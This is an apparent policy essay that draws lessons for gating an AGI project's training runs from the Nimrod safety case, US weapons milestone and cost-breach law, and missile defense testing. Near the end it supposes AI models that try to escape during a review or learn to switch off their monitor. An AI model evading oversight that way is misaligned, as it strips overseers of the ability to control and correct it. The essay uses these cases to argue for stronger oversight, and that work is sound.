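Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. In December 2009 Defense Secretary Bob Ainsworth told the House of Commons how the ministry would create a military aviation authority, change how it managed airworthiness and revise its relationship with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

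The Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010 as the single regulator of military air safety. Within six weeks it had sent guidance to the new "duty holders", named officers who are legally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. The chain of responsibility runs down from the heads of the army, navy and air force, according to FlightGlobal's *UK Military Aviation Authority boss outlines safety*.

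A duty holder has a stronger reason to read a safety case than Baber's team did, because an accident could put that officer in court. But duty holders also want to complete their missions, so they are not independent judges of the risk. The British system therefore adds a regulator that does not operate the aircraft. An AGI project could copy this by making the head of each group that uses a model personally accountable for the model's safety, while the board keeps the power to refuse.

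The new regulator contributed to delays in bringing the Voyager tanker, the Watchkeeper drone and the Airseeker surveillance aircraft into service, according to AIN's *Teething Troubles Beset New UK Military Air Safety Regime* (2014). Industry managers complained off the record, and the officers in charge were unapologetic. The delays are good evidence that the regulator could hold up a program, though not that each delay was necessary.

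The reforms took longer to reach lower ranks. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA external audit panel report annex* acknowledged in 2011–12 that the authority still had to clarify how responsibilities were divided between duty holders and the organizations that support them. Haddon-Cave had also recommended an independent audit of the authority, and auditors visited in 2012 and 2014, according to *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)*.

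Safety cases improved less than Haddon-Cave had hoped. He wanted the ministry to write them in-house, keep them short and call them "Risk Cases". Eight years after his review, he was still explaining the idea to the nuclear industry in *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* still uses the old name. It also reports that the authority's audits found people still poorly understood how to develop and use a good safety case, especially when buying a new aircraft. Too often the case was "simply a repository for the Safety evidence", with no argument to connect it. Problems missed early on then led to restrictions on how crews could use the aircraft.

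The authority commissioned a study, which reported in October 2016. The study recommended, among other things, that the authority have an endorsement role at key points in a program and before an aircraft joins the military register. The ministry was thus still working out how to get proper safety cases written at the right time, even after an accident that killed 14 people and a damning public report.

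The regulator's independence is also contested. The Military Aviation Authority belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the same ministry that buys and flies the aircraft. The ministry considers the regulator independent because it is separate from the people who design, operate, manage and maintain the aircraft. *The Elephant in the room and the case for independence*, by a retired ministry official, rejects that view. He has a long-running dispute with the ministry, but he identifies a real weakness: the defense secretary is ultimately responsible for both the regulator and the aircraft it regulates. A regulator inside an AGI project would have the same problem unless it answered to Congress.

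The Ministry of Defence's *JSP815 Element 4* (2026) also assigns responsibility to particular people, requiring commanders, managers and accountable persons throughout the ministry to ensure that suitable risk assessments are done. Inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still learn from the Nimrod case, as their technical guide, *Safety cases*, has an appendix on its shortcomings.

### Do safety cases mislead their reviewers?

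Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the method is partly to blame because safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. According to the engineer Andrew Rae's summary of her argument in System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014), regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. In *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson also complains that safety work tends to start too late and to aim at compliance rather than at building a safe system.

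MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other objections to safety cases: poor guidance on how to construct the arguments, dependence on a country's regulatory culture, and difficulty in expressing uncertainty.

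Defenders of safety cases reply that other methods have the same weakness. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked Rae why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for regulators do not suffer badly from it. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the System Safety Mailing List, describes one contributor's experience of assessors who worked the same way with or without safety cases, and of companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. He saw no systematic bias. His experience is useful, but it is one person's impression of colleagues he respected, and he did not compare how often each kind of review approved something dangerous.

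*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (System Safety Mailing List, 2014) restates Leveson's claim as the testable comparison this dispute needs: reviewers are more likely to approve an unsafe system when they judge it by a safety case than when rules require developers to apply specific precautions and tick them off. The writer thought this might be true but objected to calling it confirmation bias. Another list member replied that reviewers are biased, whatever the bias is called, if they accept a case because it is long and honest people worked hard on it.

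Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases at York, reject some of Leveson's objections because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end. But they take confirmation bias seriously and ask what evidence there is that safety cases work. The premise about timing was true for the Nimrod. Work on its safety case started more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, when the design was fixed and everyone had already decided that the aircraft was safe.

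The Nimrod example still does not prove Leveson right. The three design changes that caused the danger all came before the ministry required safety cases, so the older approval system had already missed it three times. The safety case was a fourth chance to catch the danger. It failed because people did not read or question it, and a checklist could have failed for the same reason.

Both sides can agree to look for danger instead of reassurance. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposes a method whose users look for ways the system may be unsafe. He expects more from a better process than from new notations or software. An AGI board could apply the idea by expanding the role of OpenAI's lone dissenter into a team that argues against each training run, with full access to the evidence.

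An adversarial team would make mistakes too, because a safe system can have a badly argued safety case. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed training runs are unsafe. A friendly reviewer approves all 80 safe runs but catches only six unsafe ones, so 14 of the 94 approved runs are unsafe, or 15 percent. A hostile reviewer catches 16 unsafe runs but blocks eight safe ones, so four of the 76 approved runs are unsafe, or about 5 percent. Accepting eight unnecessary delays to avoid ten unsafe runs is worthwhile if an unsafe run could cause a catastrophe, but the managers whose safe runs the reviewer blocked could fairly complain.

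## Milestone reviews, waivers and cost-breach rules in US weapons buying

Britain's defense ministry wrote its own rule requiring a safety case for the Nimrod, then let the project team decide whether the case was good enough. In the United States, Congress writes the gates for major weapons into law, including who decides, what that official must examine, and how far costs may rise before continuing the program must be justified. These rules mostly address cost and performance, not the risk of catastrophe. They are still useful for designing an AI gate because Congress has spent decades finding and closing loopholes in them, while also adding new ones.

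### Three milestones and one decision-maker

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes three gates that a major weapon program has to pass. After Milestone A, the builders develop and test the riskiest technologies. After Milestone B, they turn a preliminary design into one that a factory can build. Production can begin after Milestone C.

At each gate, a single official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the program may continue. For the costliest and most complex programs, this is usually the under secretary in charge of acquisition, the job John Betti held during the A-12 program. For others, it can be the acquisition chief of one of the armed services. Both officials work for the department that wants the weapon.

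The rules cover programs that will spend more than about $525 million on research or $3.1 billion on purchases, in 2020 dollars. An AGI project would easily exceed the first figure. But the legal definition excludes any "highly sensitive classified program", and the Pentagon has also taken missile defense out of the normal process. If Congress wanted these gates to apply to a secret AGI project, it would have to say so in the law that created the project.

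### How certification became consideration

At Milestone B, the department commits to developing a particular system. Until December 2024, the milestone decision authority could not approve this step without certifying a list of facts. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), the official had to assess the preliminary design and certify on that basis that the program was highly likely to accomplish its mission. The list also covered affordability, the availability of funding and whether the technology had worked in a realistic setting.

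The official could waive these requirements to meet critical national security objectives, but could not delegate the decision. The original 2006 law gave the official 30 days to send Congress the waiver and the reasons for it in writing. From 2009, every budget document about the program also had to state prominently that the program had not met the requirements, until it met them. The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* gives the history of these provisions.

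In December 2024 Congress repealed both the certification and the waiver. Under the current Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the official only has to confirm that he or she *considered* a list of factors, such as whether the technology has worked in a realistic setting.

The change matters when the answer to one of those questions is no. If a missile's guidance system had worked only in a laboratory, the old law required the official to refuse approval or sign a waiver that Congress would see. Now the official can consider the problem and approve the missile anyway, and nobody has to report an exception because the approval breaks no requirement.

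Some binding duties remain. The official must ensure that there is enough information to proceed, that the program is affordable and that the plans for production are sound. The official must also sign a record of the decision and send it to Congress within 15 days, and the defense committees can then demand an explanation. But the official need only state in the record that they considered the factors, so a committee might not know which one to ask about.

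Officials had some reason to want a shorter list, because Congress had kept adding items. By 2021 one paragraph of the certification had items lettered A to P, including a plan for maintaining the weapon over its lifetime. An official who must certify that many things may not look hard at any of them. But Congress weakened nearly all the items at once, when it could have kept the few that mattered most and dropped the rest.

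The same choice of verb could make a law on AGI ineffective. If the law required the board only to consider a safety case, and not to find that the model was safe enough, the board could read a case listing many unresolved hazards and still lawfully approve the run.

### Testing before full production

Another law bars a major program from going beyond a small initial production run until it has completed operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the services that buy the weapons, must report to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon worked. The law does not require the weapon to pass the tests, so the secretary can put a poor weapon into full production, but only after Congress has received the report.

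In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office to 46 people, about half its former size, and ended its contractor support. Its legal duties did not change, so fewer people have to check the same kinds of tests. The office has kept at least some influence. After the Army changed its plans for testing an air-defense launcher, a test official warned that the trials might not represent real conditions. By November 2025 the program had gone back to the original test conditions, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

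The Army put production ahead of test results with its IVAS headset, which was meant to show soldiers information about the battlefield. The program used the "middle tier", a faster route meant to deliver prototypes or finished equipment within five years. Soldiers who tried the first version in operational tests disliked it, and the program held no such tests of the second. The Army nevertheless built almost 10,000 headsets. An Army evaluation found that they were hard to wear and no better than existing equipment, so they will stay in storage.

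An AGI project could treat a model's first limited internal use as its small production run. A few people would use a few copies for ordinary tasks, while testers from outside the team that built the model watched. The project could not run thousands of copies until the testers had reported. For the most dangerous abilities, the report should have to be favorable, because a bad model might act on its own, which is a more serious risk than wasting money on an unused headset.

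A related rule usefully limits when a test can be waived. Before full production, the builders of some systems must also fire live weapons at them to see how well they survive. Under the U.S. Code, the defense secretary can waive these tests if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but generally has to certify that to Congress before Milestone B, when nobody knows how the tests would turn out or how late the program will be. An AGI project could likewise require its leaders to request any test waiver before training starts, so that they could not use one to escape a bad result.

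### What counts as a breach

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 governs what happens when a weapon's unit cost rises. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains that Congress measures unit cost in two ways. One divides the total cost of development, purchases and construction by the number of units, and the other divides only the cost of purchases.

A breach is significant if either measure rises 15 percent above the program's current baseline or 30 percent above its original one. It is critical at 25 percent above the current baseline or 50 percent above the original.

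Congress added the original baseline in the fiscal 2006 defense authorization act because a program could otherwise avoid a breach by resetting its baseline. For example, if a missile started at $100 million, the department could avoid a breach by setting a new baseline after each 14 percent rise.

| Rise | Unit cost | Above current baseline | Above original baseline | Breach under the 2006 rule |
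|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $114.0 million | 14% | 14% | None |
| Second | $130.0 million | 14% | Just under 30% | None |
| Third | $148.2 million | 14% | 48% | Significant |
| Fourth | $168.9 million | 14% | 69% | Critical |

The missile never breaches the cost limits if its cost is compared only with the current baseline, even though by the third step it costs 48 percent more than Congress was first told. Compared with the original baseline, the increase is a significant breach at that step and a critical one at the next.

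Unit cost can also be a misleading measure of overspending. Suppose the Air Force spends $10 billion developing an aircraft and plans to buy 100 at $100 million each, so each aircraft costs $200 million including development. If Congress halves the order, that figure rises to $300 million, which is a critical breach even though nobody has overspent. The Congressional Research Service found that cuts in quantity had directly caused some breaches.

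A manager could use the same arithmetic to hide a real overrun. If the price of each aircraft rose to $150 million, promising to buy 200 instead of 100 would keep the whole program's cost per aircraft at $200 million. The overrun would still show in the measure that leaves out development, which would rise from $100 million to $150 million. An AGI project that tracked only the share of tasks in which a model misbehaved would also need a second measure, because its staff could lower the share by giving the model a million easy tasks while the number of serious incidents stayed the same or rose.

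### Ended unless somebody signs

After a significant breach, the department has to tell Congress. After a critical one, the law presumes that the program will end. The defense secretary must find the root cause and have the department estimate the cost of finishing the program, changing it or replacing it. Then the secretary must terminate the program unless he or she certifies to Congress, within a 60-day period tied to the program's next cost report, that:

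1. The program is essential to national security.
2. No acceptable alternative would cost less.
3. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment has found the new cost estimates reasonable.
4. The program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it.
5. Its management can control costs from now on.

If a program survives a cost breach, the U.S. Code requires the secretary to restructure it and withdraw its latest milestone approval. The program generally needs a new approval before it can sign new contracts or extend old ones. The milestone decision authority can allow some contracts sooner to avoid wasting resources during the restructuring, and can keep the old approval in force by making certain written findings about the cause of the breach.

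The third ground is the most useful for designing an AI gate, because it depends on a finding by another official. The first is nearly useless as a restraint, because the department would hardly have started a major nuclear weapon program without thinking the weapon essential, and a cost breach does not change that belief.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III, a silo-based nuclear missile in service since the 1970s. Sentinel passed Milestone B in September 2020, when the law still required certification. On January 18, 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the program had a critical breach.

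In July, after a review of almost six months, the Department of Defense announced that a reasonably modified program would cost $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the 2020 estimate of about $78 billion. Most of the growth came from the launch sites and command centers, not the missile. William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition, certified the program on all five grounds, withdrew its Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure it.

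LaPlante did not hide Sentinel's overrun or protect the old approval, but he led the review, certified that the program should continue, and controlled its next gate as milestone decision authority. The law allowed one official to do all three and required only the finding on cost to come from someone else.

The restructuring has gone further than LaPlante's estimate assumed. The Air Force now plans to build new silos instead of converting old ones. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* reports that the Air Force called its earlier plan "unachievable" in an October 2026 notice. The program LaPlante certified in 2024 is therefore not quite the one the Air Force will build.

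There is still no new cost estimate for Sentinel. In February 2026 officials promised one by the end of the year, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026). In April General Dale White, who runs the program, told senators that the estimate would be finished in the summer, as Salem (2026) reported in *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*. In September he told reporters, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now", but he still expected Milestone B by the end of the year, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026). Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reports that the Milestone B decision could come in December.

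If both dates hold, the official who signs will have had the final number for only a few weeks. The Pentagon's cost office has worked alongside the program this time, so its analysts should know the data better than Christle's did when they first saw the A-12 reports. Still, reviewers come under pressure when the decision date stays fixed while the evidence is delayed. The revised environmental review of the new silos, which might also change the plan, will not be finished until spring 2028.

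The Sentinel missile program has continued despite losing its approval. In September the Air Force finished stacking an unarmed missile on a California test pad and completed a design review for its first flight, which it expects in June 2027. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) gave a later date, March 2028, and officials dismissed GAO's concerns about the program as out of date. GAO also warned that the software was behind schedule and that the Air Force might have to keep the Minuteman until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. Because the Minuteman is old and has no other replacement, any official deciding whether to approve Sentinel has a strong reason to do so.

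When Sentinel lost its approval, it also lost its baselines, including the original one, so the overrun Congress has already accepted will not count toward the next breach. If the new baseline is $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, the next critical breach will come at about $176 billion, which is 126 percent above the 2020 estimate.

### How often a breach ends a program

Few critical breaches have ended in cancellation, and certification is the usual outcome. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008 and its Ground Mobile Radio in 2011 after such breaches. The Congressional Research Service counts 12 critical breaches in the ten years from 2012 but does not give the number that led to cancellation, so a reliable rate is not available. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a fact sheet proposing changes to the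 law, objects that the secretary can reinstate a program however large its overruns or delays.

Nunn-McCurdy seldom ends a program, but it may still restrain programs, because managers who fear a breach may estimate costs more honestly or cut features early. Breaches of both kinds fell from an average of 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. Congress strengthened the law in 2009, in the middle of that decline, which may have helped. But the law does not cover the middle tier, where the department now plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its most expensive programs, so some later overruns will not appear in the breach count.

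The process is also slow. More than 300 days can pass between a program manager correctly suspecting a critical breach and the department's certification, according to critics cited in a Congressional Research Service report that Inside Defense quotes.

### The reformers' case

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to speed up its buying, and in November Hegseth issued a plan to turn the "Defense Acquisition System" into a "Warfighting Acquisition System". According to GAO, the department will manage groups of related weapons together instead of one program at a time. It will also replace the formal study that compares a program's weapon with the alternatives, and it will fit test plans to each program's size and type. In December Congress made speed part of the system's legal purpose. It also removed one of the Milestone B factors, a check by a council of senior officers on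 whether the military needed the weapon.

Sentinel already has a version of the new arrangement. White has direct authority to make decisions on several critical weapons, which he said lets the Air Force "resolve tradeoffs quickly", according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

The reformers' best evidence is the old system's record. Despite the milestones, major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. GAO has found that two decades of earlier reforms did not improve the results. More than half of the Nunn-McCurdy breaches between 2012 and 2021 came after Milestone C, when the programs had already passed all three gates. The milestones also encourage managers to fix every requirement at the start, then spend years complying with a design that users may no longer want. Successful companies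 instead build a simple version early and improve it as people use it.

If reviews take months and nearly every program passes, they delay programs but stop few of them. Soldiers keep using old equipment during the delay, and that harm does not appear in any review.

However, the 12-year average includes time spent both repairing weapons and waiting for signatures, and GAO's figures do not separate the two. A 2017 RAND study of Air Force programs, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, found that those with extreme cost growth had typically passed Milestone B too early. That suggests officials should have applied the gate more strictly. The middle tier, which has fewer reviews, also tests the reformers' claim. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of its 40 programs started with immature technology, and seven of the eight on this route that GAO reviewed in 2026 still had immature technology.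 GAO recommended a stricter condition for entry, and the department agreed.

The reformers are right that a gate should not fix a design years ahead. But a board can let researchers change their plans freely and still bar them from building a model ten times larger until they have shown that the present one is under control.

### Turning the weapons rules into AI gates

Four of these legal mechanisms could work in a government AGI project, but they would need changes because the danger can grow faster than a budget does.

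| Device | Use in an AGI project | Change from the weapons rule |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of termination | After a serious incident, work stays stopped unless the board certifies that it can resume | Work stops before the review, not after it |
| Original baseline | The board compares each model's risk with that of the first approved model as well as the latest | The original stays in force after a new approval |
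| Reported waiver | Every report to Congress repeats the waiver until the project meets the requirement | The waiver also has an expiry date |
| Withdrawn approval | The project needs a new safety case before it can scale again | The withdrawal also covers models already in use |

The presumption of a halt would need different grounds for certification for an AGI project, because leaders would always call the project essential to national security. The board should have to certify claims that evidence could disprove: that investigators had found the cause of the incident, that a separate team had tested the repair, and that the risk-monitoring team put the remaining risk below the legal limit. The weapons rule on alternatives would carry over well. Before resuming, the project would have to show that a smaller training run or a less capable model could not do the job at lower risk.

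Nunn-McCurdy lets a program keep spending during the review. A few more months of overspending on Sentinel would have been expensive but bearable. An AGI project would need to stop before the review, because a model that had tried to escape could succeed during a review of the same length.

The original baseline should apply to risk as well as to computation, where AI companies have trouble with baselines. Suppose a board approves a first model with an estimated 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster, then lets each successor be up to 14 percent riskier than the one before. The tenth successor could be 3.7 times as risky as the first model. If the board also had to refuse any model more than 50 percent riskier than the first, and each successor used the full 14 percent, it would refuse the fourth successor. Risk estimates are much less certain than the price of a missile, so the board would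 also need to check that the method of estimating had not changed between models, because more optimistic assumptions alone could make a model look safer.

A waiver stands out only if it departs from a firm requirement, and Congress gave up the firm requirement at Milestone B. Each report of a waiver should state what evidence is missing, why the requirement was waived and who signed the waiver. Some Nunn-McCurdy reports give only "cost growth" as the reason for a breach, which does not explain it, and an AGI project could just as easily report that it had waived a test for "operational reasons".

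Withdrawing approval works best if the builders have to report problems themselves. Under the Milestone B law, a program manager must immediately tell the decision authority about any change that undermines the basis for approval, and the authority may then rescind the approval. Nuclear contractors have a similar duty when they learn that a safety analysis may be inadequate. Sentinel's builders could reasonably keep assembling a missile without Milestone B approval, since an unarmed missile on a test pad had not caused the breach. An AI model that had lost its approval would itself be the hazard, so the project should also cut the model's permissions until the board votes again.

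## Missile defense fielded before it was tested

The Pentagon took the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system out of the usual process at the start, so it could not lose its milestone approval as Sentinel did. GMD is supposed to protect the United States from a few long-range missiles fired by a country such as North Korea. Interceptor rockets in Alaska and California carry a "kill vehicle" into space, where it has to find and hit the incoming warhead. President George W. Bush ordered the first interceptors into service in 2004. In the next two tests, the interceptors failed to launch.

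### An exemption for the whole program

At Donald Rumsfeld's confirmation hearing for defense secretary in January 2001, Senator Edward Kennedy asked whether missile defense would have to pass a field test. Rumsfeld said he would "really like to avoid setting up hurdles", according to the transcript in AIP's *Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld on National Missile Defense Testing* (2001). That December, Congress warned the Pentagon not to adopt a structure that limited oversight by its testing and financial reviewers, according to the Arms Control Association's *BMDO Renamed 'Missile Defense Agency'*.

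Two weeks later, Rumsfeld turned the existing missile defense office into the Missile Defense Agency and gave it much of the freedom Congress had warned about. His memo of January 2, 2002, exempted the agency from the rule that commanders must specify what a new weapon has to do. It also freed the agency from cost and schedule reporting and from much of the test office's oversight, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002). Pete Aldridge, the under secretary for acquisition, said the usual oversight often meant intrusive paperwork and overlapping requests for information.

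The agency's director, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, defended the change before a Senate subcommittee. In *Reorganization of The Missile Defense Program*, Kadish (2002) argued that nobody could predict which missiles an enemy would have or which technology would stop them. The agency would therefore set goals that "can be changed as necessary" and build the system in two-year blocks. A council of senior Pentagon officials would review the work more often than ordinary milestone reviews, which can be years apart. The council had some force, since Kadish could cite a Navy missile defense program that the department had recently cancelled.

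Kadish also promised that the agency would obey every law on operational testing. But his plan placed those tests just before the agency handed a weapon to one of the armed services to buy and operate. GMD entered service while the agency still ran it as a development program, so it did not have to pass them first. A state AGI project could similarly avoid a gate on deployment by classifying every use of a model as research.

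### A date instead of a standard

Bush's directive of December 16, 2002, *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense*, called recent test results "impressive". The latest test had failed five days earlier, when the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. Still, the four tests before that had all hit, and the overall record was five hits in eight attempts. All eight used prototypes rather than the version the agency would field.

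The directive ordered an "initial set of capabilities" starting in 2004 and ruled out any "final, fixed" design. The next day, Bush called these capabilities "modest" in his *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative* (2002). A 1999 law quoted in the directive called for an "effective" system, but the directive did not define "effective" or set a success rate. Officials therefore had a deadline to meet, but no performance standard that the system could fail.

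The agency attempted no intercepts during the two years between Bush's order and the start of service. On December 12, 2004, The Washington Times (2004) reported that a limited system was in place, and the next test failed three days later.

The record up to 2014 comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), a report critical of the program.

| Date | Outcome | What happened |
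|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to October 2002 | 5 hits, 2 misses | Prototypes |
| December 2002 | Miss | Kill vehicle did not separate |
| December 2004 | No launch | Software error in an automatic check |
| February 2005 | No launch | A support in the silo did not retract |
| September 2006 | Disputed | A glancing blow |
| September 2007 | Hit | No decoys |
| December 2008 | Hit | Decoys did not deploy |
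| January 2010 | Miss | Workers had left out a wire in the kill vehicle |
| December 2010 | Miss | Vibration upset the guidance system |
| July 2013 | Miss | Kill vehicle did not separate |
| June 2014 | Hit | Faulty guidance part replaced |
| May 2017 | Hit | Simpler conditions than a real attack, according to critics |
| March 2019 | Hit | First test with two interceptors |

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) counts five hits in eight tests from 2007 to 2019, or 63 percent. This count leaves out the two failed launches, which did not use the production version, and the 2006 test, in which the agency had not planned an intercept. If all three count as failures, the record since December 2004 is five hits in eleven tests, or 45 percent.

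Eight tests are too few to establish a success rate. With five hits in eight, the true rate could be as low as 29 percent at 95 percent confidence. The military plans to fire several interceptors at each missile. If interceptors fail independently, four would stop a missile about 98 percent of the time if each had a 63 percent chance of success, and about 75 percent of the time if each had a 29 percent chance. But if all four shared a design flaw, like the one that caused the December 2010 miss, they might all fail.

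### Tests that came after the decisions

The production version of the interceptor first flew in December 2005, after the agency had fielded ten of them. It did not clearly destroy a target in a test until September 2007, almost three years after the system entered service.

*Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)*, the Pentagon test office's assessment for fiscal 2005, reported that test schedules kept slipping, partly because the program had been too optimistic about how quickly it could develop and integrate the parts. The office could not rely on computer simulations instead, because it lacked the flight data to check them. It concluded only that the system "may have some inherent defensive capability" against a small attack. During the same year, the Missile Defense Agency put six more interceptors in silos at Fort Greely, Alaska.

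GAO reached a similar conclusion in March 2006. The Missile Defense Agency had fielded equipment faster than planned, but it had fielded only half of the 20 interceptors it aimed for, and flight-test delays kept it from verifying how well the system worked. GAO also questioned the performance of some interceptors because the program had neglected quality control.

The agency also changed its baselines. It exceeded the $6.7 billion cost goal for the first two-year block by about $1 billion, and would have exceeded it by more if it had not deferred some work to the next block, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*. In its review of fiscal 2009, GAO could assess less than before because the agency had removed key schedule and performance goals from its annual report.

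The delays continued long after the rush to meet Bush's date. From fiscal 2010 to 2019, the agency carried out only 37 percent of its planned flight tests on schedule. Early plans for GMD called for up to four flight tests a year, but the program averaged less than one. The two-interceptor test of March 2019 was 13 years late, according to Inside Defense. By then, several presidents had relied on a defense based on the assumption that the military could fire more than one interceptor at a missile.

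### Repairs after fielding

In 2007 the agency began refurbishing interceptors it had already delivered. The refurbished kill vehicle in the July 2013 test had 24 or 25 improvements but still failed. The agency blamed a leaking battery, but a Pentagon testing official doubted that explanation because ground tests had not reproduced the fault.

The agency repeated the mistake with its second kill vehicle. It committed to building the new version in 2004, before it had finished developing the first, and delivered 12 interceptors without a successful test, according to a GAO account reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. After the guidance failure of December 2010, it stopped deliveries until the new version hit a target in June 2014. The halt was a gate, but it came after the agency had delivered 12 interceptors that might need repairs. The cost of confirming in flight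 tests that the new version worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to Defense Daily.

A third kill vehicle never flew, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2019 after spending $1.21 billion. Its designers had reused parts from a Navy interceptor because the parts seemed mature and cheap. Experts warned about those parts in 2010, but in 2015 the agency waived the Navy program's requirements because a redesign would have cost too much and taken too long. The cancellation left few spare interceptors for tests, so the agency had not yet shown that GMD's production interceptors could hit a missile at night or stop several missiles at once.

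### The case for an early defense

Rumsfeld argued that a missile can change other countries' behavior even if nobody fires it. He told Kennedy that the United States could never have assembled a coalition against Saddam Hussein if Saddam had shown that he had a nuclear missile just before he invaded Kuwait. Even a limited defense would make such a threat less useful. Rumsfeld also pointed to Corona, the first American spy satellite program, which failed at least 11 times before it worked.

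North Korea gave his supporters an example when it launched a long-range missile in July 2006. The agency's new director, Lieutenant General Henry Obering, said GMD could have shot it down. Rumsfeld was more cautious and wanted to see a full test of the system first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *President Obama's Missile Defense Policy* (Dodge, 2016) adds that Barack Obama called missile defenses "unproven" when he was a candidate but had to appreciate their value once he was president.

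The defenders are right that a country is better off with an interceptor that works 30 percent of the time than with none, as long as its leaders know how unreliable it is, but they may not know. Obering called the September 2006 test "a total success", and more than five years passed before the head of the test office told Congress that the collision would not have destroyed the warhead. A president who trusted Obering's account might have taken a larger risk in a crisis.

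The argument for fielding an imperfect missile defense early also depends on failure doing little harm. If an interceptor fails to launch, the country is roughly as exposed as it would have been without one. An AI model that fails could itself do damage, so the argument is much weaker for AGI.

### What Congress restored

Congress gradually took back some control. GMD had operated largely as a research program, and Kadish had told the Senate that the price of each weapon would be available only after a decision to produce it. According to the Missile Defense Agency (2009), the defense authorization act for fiscal 2008 required the agency to divide its budget among four kinds of appropriation, including research and procurement. That made it harder to buy weapons with research money.

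After three failed tests in a row, Congress ordered the Pentagon to submit a plan for fixing GMD. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the plan arrived seven months late and that GAO found it too vague for Congress to judge. A law passed in December 2016 required a GMD flight test every year, with several exceptions. The Missile Defense Agency hit targets in 2017 and 2019 but attempted no intercept in 2018.

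These measures gave Congress more information and created pressure to test, but none made fielding depend on the result of a test. The agency also stayed outside the normal acquisition process.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile shield, which he later named Golden Dome. He promised to have it in place within three years for $175 billion and said it would stop "close to 100%" of missiles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*. Few if any of the experts consulted thought that was possible for that money in that time.

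It is unclear whether Golden Dome as a whole has a formal exemption like Rumsfeld's. Parts of it have the same freedom as GMD, since about $9.6 billion of the $13.4 billion for Golden Dome in the fiscal 2026 defense spending bill was for Missile Defense Agency programs. Congress complained that it had too little information to oversee the work, and the bill called for a spending plan, quarterly updates and a master test plan, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds*. The bill also used the familiar goal of an "initial operational capability" by 2028.

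In June 2026 Hegseth announced that the program's first test had destroyed every incoming threat, according to VOA Dari's *هیگست*. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large-scale tests focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons. Testing those links early is sensible, but it doesn't show that the shield could stop a real attack.

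Outsiders will find it harder to compile a test record for Golden Dome than for GMD. The Pentagon has declined to say how many interceptors it plans, though it disclosed that number for earlier systems. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the test office removed all its public reports from its website in August and that two members of Congress demanded an explanation. Much of what the public knows about GMD's early problems came from those reports.

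### When an AI test slips and training does not

Suppose an AGI project starts a training run every six months, each using ten times as much computation as the last. A run takes three months, which leaves three months to test the finished model. The tests turn out to take eight months, and only one team can do them. The computers are ready, so the project's leaders keep the training dates and provisionally approve each run.

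| Model tested | Next run starts | Test result arrives | Result is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 11 | 5 months |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 19 | 7 months |
| Third | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months |

When the third result arrives, the fifth model has just finished training with 100 times as much computation as the tested model. Everyone can say that the project tests every model, but no result has arrived in time to stop the next run.

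Suppose the first result shows that the model learned to switch off its monitor. By month 11, staff have been using the second model, trained by the same methods, for two months. They have to repair that model and check all the code and training data it has written, and the third run is due to start a month later. This is harder than repairing an interceptor, which stays in its silo until somebody works on it.

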